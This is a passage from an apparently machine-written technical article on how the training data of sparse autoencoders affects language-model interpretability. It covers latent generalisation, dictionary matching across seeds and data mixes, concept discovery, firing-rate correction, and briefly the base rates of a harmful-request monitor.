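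In layer 31, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 on unseen SQuAD questions and the probes about 0.9. The researchers then applied both to four other datasets:

- On a second set of questions about short passages, a few of the latents matched the probe.
- On equations, where an unanswerable item contains an undefined variable, several latents and the probe did well.
- On questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people, some latents did well but the probe did badly.
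- On yes/no questions about passages, the latents did badly.

Results were generally worse in layer 20. Rewording the instructions made little difference to either method, so the difficulty comes from the kind of question. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets it was no better than the best single latent.

The researchers searched each dataset separately and found latents with accuracy above 0.8 for every dataset. They conclude that good latents exist and that the usual search misses them. But a latent that works on one dataset doesn't necessarily represent answerability. A latent for famous names could succeed on the celebrity questions, and the researchers suspect that layer 20 has special latents for knowledge about celebrities.

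The study didn't retrain any SAEs, so it measures the harm from choosing latents on one dataset, which is only part of the harm from training on one. Oversampling could add to the problem because, if the extra text contains only one kind of unanswerable question, a latent for that kind may lower the loss as much as a general one would.

Probes can also generalize unreliably. Heindrich and colleagues trained ten probes on different samples of SQuAD, and their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A practical safeguard for both latents and probes is to test each candidate on several independent datasets before relying on it.

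### Dictionaries that no longer match

Researchers who change the training mix often want to know which latents the change added. This requires matching the new dictionary with the old one, and the two may have little in common. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) compares how several training choices affect SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. A latent counts as matched if its decoder direction is similar enough to one in the other SAE.

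| Difference between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Training text | 6% to 29% |
| Sparsity | 33% to 56% |
| Architecture | 43% to 60% |
| Random seed, 12,288 latents | 55% to 56% |
| Width, larger dictionary matched to smaller | 22% to 47% |
| Width, smaller dictionary matched to larger | 73% to 89% |

Training text had the largest effect. The lowest figure is for TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, against RedPajama, a large web-crawled collection. Only 29% of latents matched even between dictionaries trained on The Pile and RedPajama, which are both broad. The figures for width are low because a dictionary of 3,072 latents has no room for most of the contents of one with 12,288.

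These results come from one small model and mostly from single pairs of SAEs, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. Several latents could also match the same counterpart, which the author says may have slightly inflated the figures.

The random seed alone can change a large part of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different seeds. By the same strict matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues used, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents, compared with the 30% already mentioned for Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of one SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs.

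Suppose researchers add medical text and find that 60% of the latents are new. Changing only the seed could have produced a similar figure. To separate the effect of the text from that of the seed, they need to train with at least two seeds for each mix, which at least doubles the training compute. The effect of the seed also depends on the architecture. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more across seeds than TopK SAEs do.

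More data can make SAEs trained with different seeds agree more, but it may not do the same for SAEs trained on different mixes of text. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same directions as one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. One condition is that both runs use the same mix of text. Reshaping the mix breaks that condition, so SAEs trained on the original and reshaped mixes may still learn different directions, even with unlimited data.

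Some of the mismatch matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 TopK SAEs for GPT-2 that differ only in their seed. Unstable latents, which almost never reappeared in other runs, fired at 0.18% of positions on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, which nearly always did. Deleting unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and prediction than deleting a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents also spanned much the same subspace in every run. Longer training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

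The same researchers pooled latents from several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and tuned it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. But unstable latents tend to fire rarely, so selecting for stability may discard the latents for rare concepts that oversampling added. Fine-tuning an existing SAE, as in stage-wise model diffing, avoids part of the matching problem.

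### Concepts nobody thought to include

Researchers can oversample a concept only if they know enough about it to find text that contains it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name the relevant concept in advance. That concept may still be familiar. For instance, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts which headlines people click.

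The best-known negative results for SAEs concern tasks that start from a named concept. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than classifiers trained on raw activations. In a separate comparison on 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting and fine-tuning were both better at making a model produce them.

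SAEs did better on open-ended tasks. In a study of news headlines, researchers trained an SAE on vectors that represent whole texts, selected the latents that predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

If Peng and colleagues are right, oversampling one known concept improves SAEs for working with that concept, which a probe often does better. It also makes them worse at discovering unknown concepts. In the two-class example, balancing the mix takes 3,000 latents away from web text. If each stood for one concept, the dictionary would lose the 3,000 rarest web concepts it used to cover, without anyone choosing which to drop.

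But researchers can choose a domain without knowing its concepts, so training on domain text can help them discover concepts within it. The headline study used an SAE trained on the kind of text being explained, and SAEs trained on speeches in the US Congress learned concepts such as postal reform and criticism of inaction. The problem arises when researchers select passages because they contain a concept already on their list.

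Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider working with known concepts more important than discovering new ones, and they cite recent work in which SAEs do better on tasks involving known concepts.

### Firing rates on an artificial mix

A latent's firing rate on a reshaped training mix is a poor guide to how often it fires in use. Suppose a latent for medicine doses also responds to quantities in recipes, and fires at 1% of medical positions and 0.001% of all others. Its firing rate is about 0.002% in natural text with 0.1% medical content, but about 0.5% in a mix that is half medical, which is roughly 250 times higher.

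The example passages change too. In the half-medical mix, 99.9% of the firings are in medical text, so a person or a language model would probably describe the latent as one for doses. In natural text, only half the firings are medical, so that description would be wrong about the other half.

If the mix consists of known kinds of text, researchers can correct the rate. With $r_{ic}$ for the firing rate of latent $i$ in text of kind $c$, and $p_c$ for that kind's natural share, the rate in natural text is

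$$\sum_c p_c\, r_{ic} .$$

This works only if the passages sampled from each kind of text are typical of that kind. A medical sample chosen for its mentions of one disease would still give a misleading rate for that disease. It is safer to run the finished SAE on a sample of the original data, which requires no retraining. But measuring a very rare latent takes a large sample. At a rate of $10^{-8}$ per token, collecting 20 examples takes about 2 billion tokens.

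Reshaping the training data can also change when latents fire, and a better sample can't correct that. For example, the SAEs trained on farthest-point samples had fewer latents active on ordinary text than the target number.

### Matching the mix to the use

The best starting point for a general dictionary is to train it on broad text that resembles its expected use and to make it as wide as the compute budget allows. The two-class example suggests that modestly increasing the share of an important domain does little harm. If much better coverage is needed later, the SAE can be fine-tuned, or a second one can be trained on its errors. Publishing the training mix and dictionaries from at least two seeds would help other researchers judge whether a difference between dictionaries is meaningful.

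A monitor for a known risk should usually start with a probe on the raw activations. If an SAE adds something, such as a latent that people can inspect, oversampling the risky topic in its training data makes sense, because lower fidelity on unrelated text matters less for a monitor. The monitor still needs to be tested on prompts from other sources, and its false-alarm rate should be measured on natural traffic. Suppose it catches every harmful request and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, 99.9% of its alarms are correct, but if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, about 9% of its alarms are correct.

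An open-ended search needs text from the setting under study, in its natural proportions. To look for unexpected behaviour in a chat model, researchers would use ordinary conversations, without adding examples of behaviours they already suspect. A wide dictionary and several seeds increase the chance of finding something rare. Latents that detect a concept imperfectly are still useful, because once researchers have used one to identify a possible concept, they can label the text for it directly and check whether the pattern is real.
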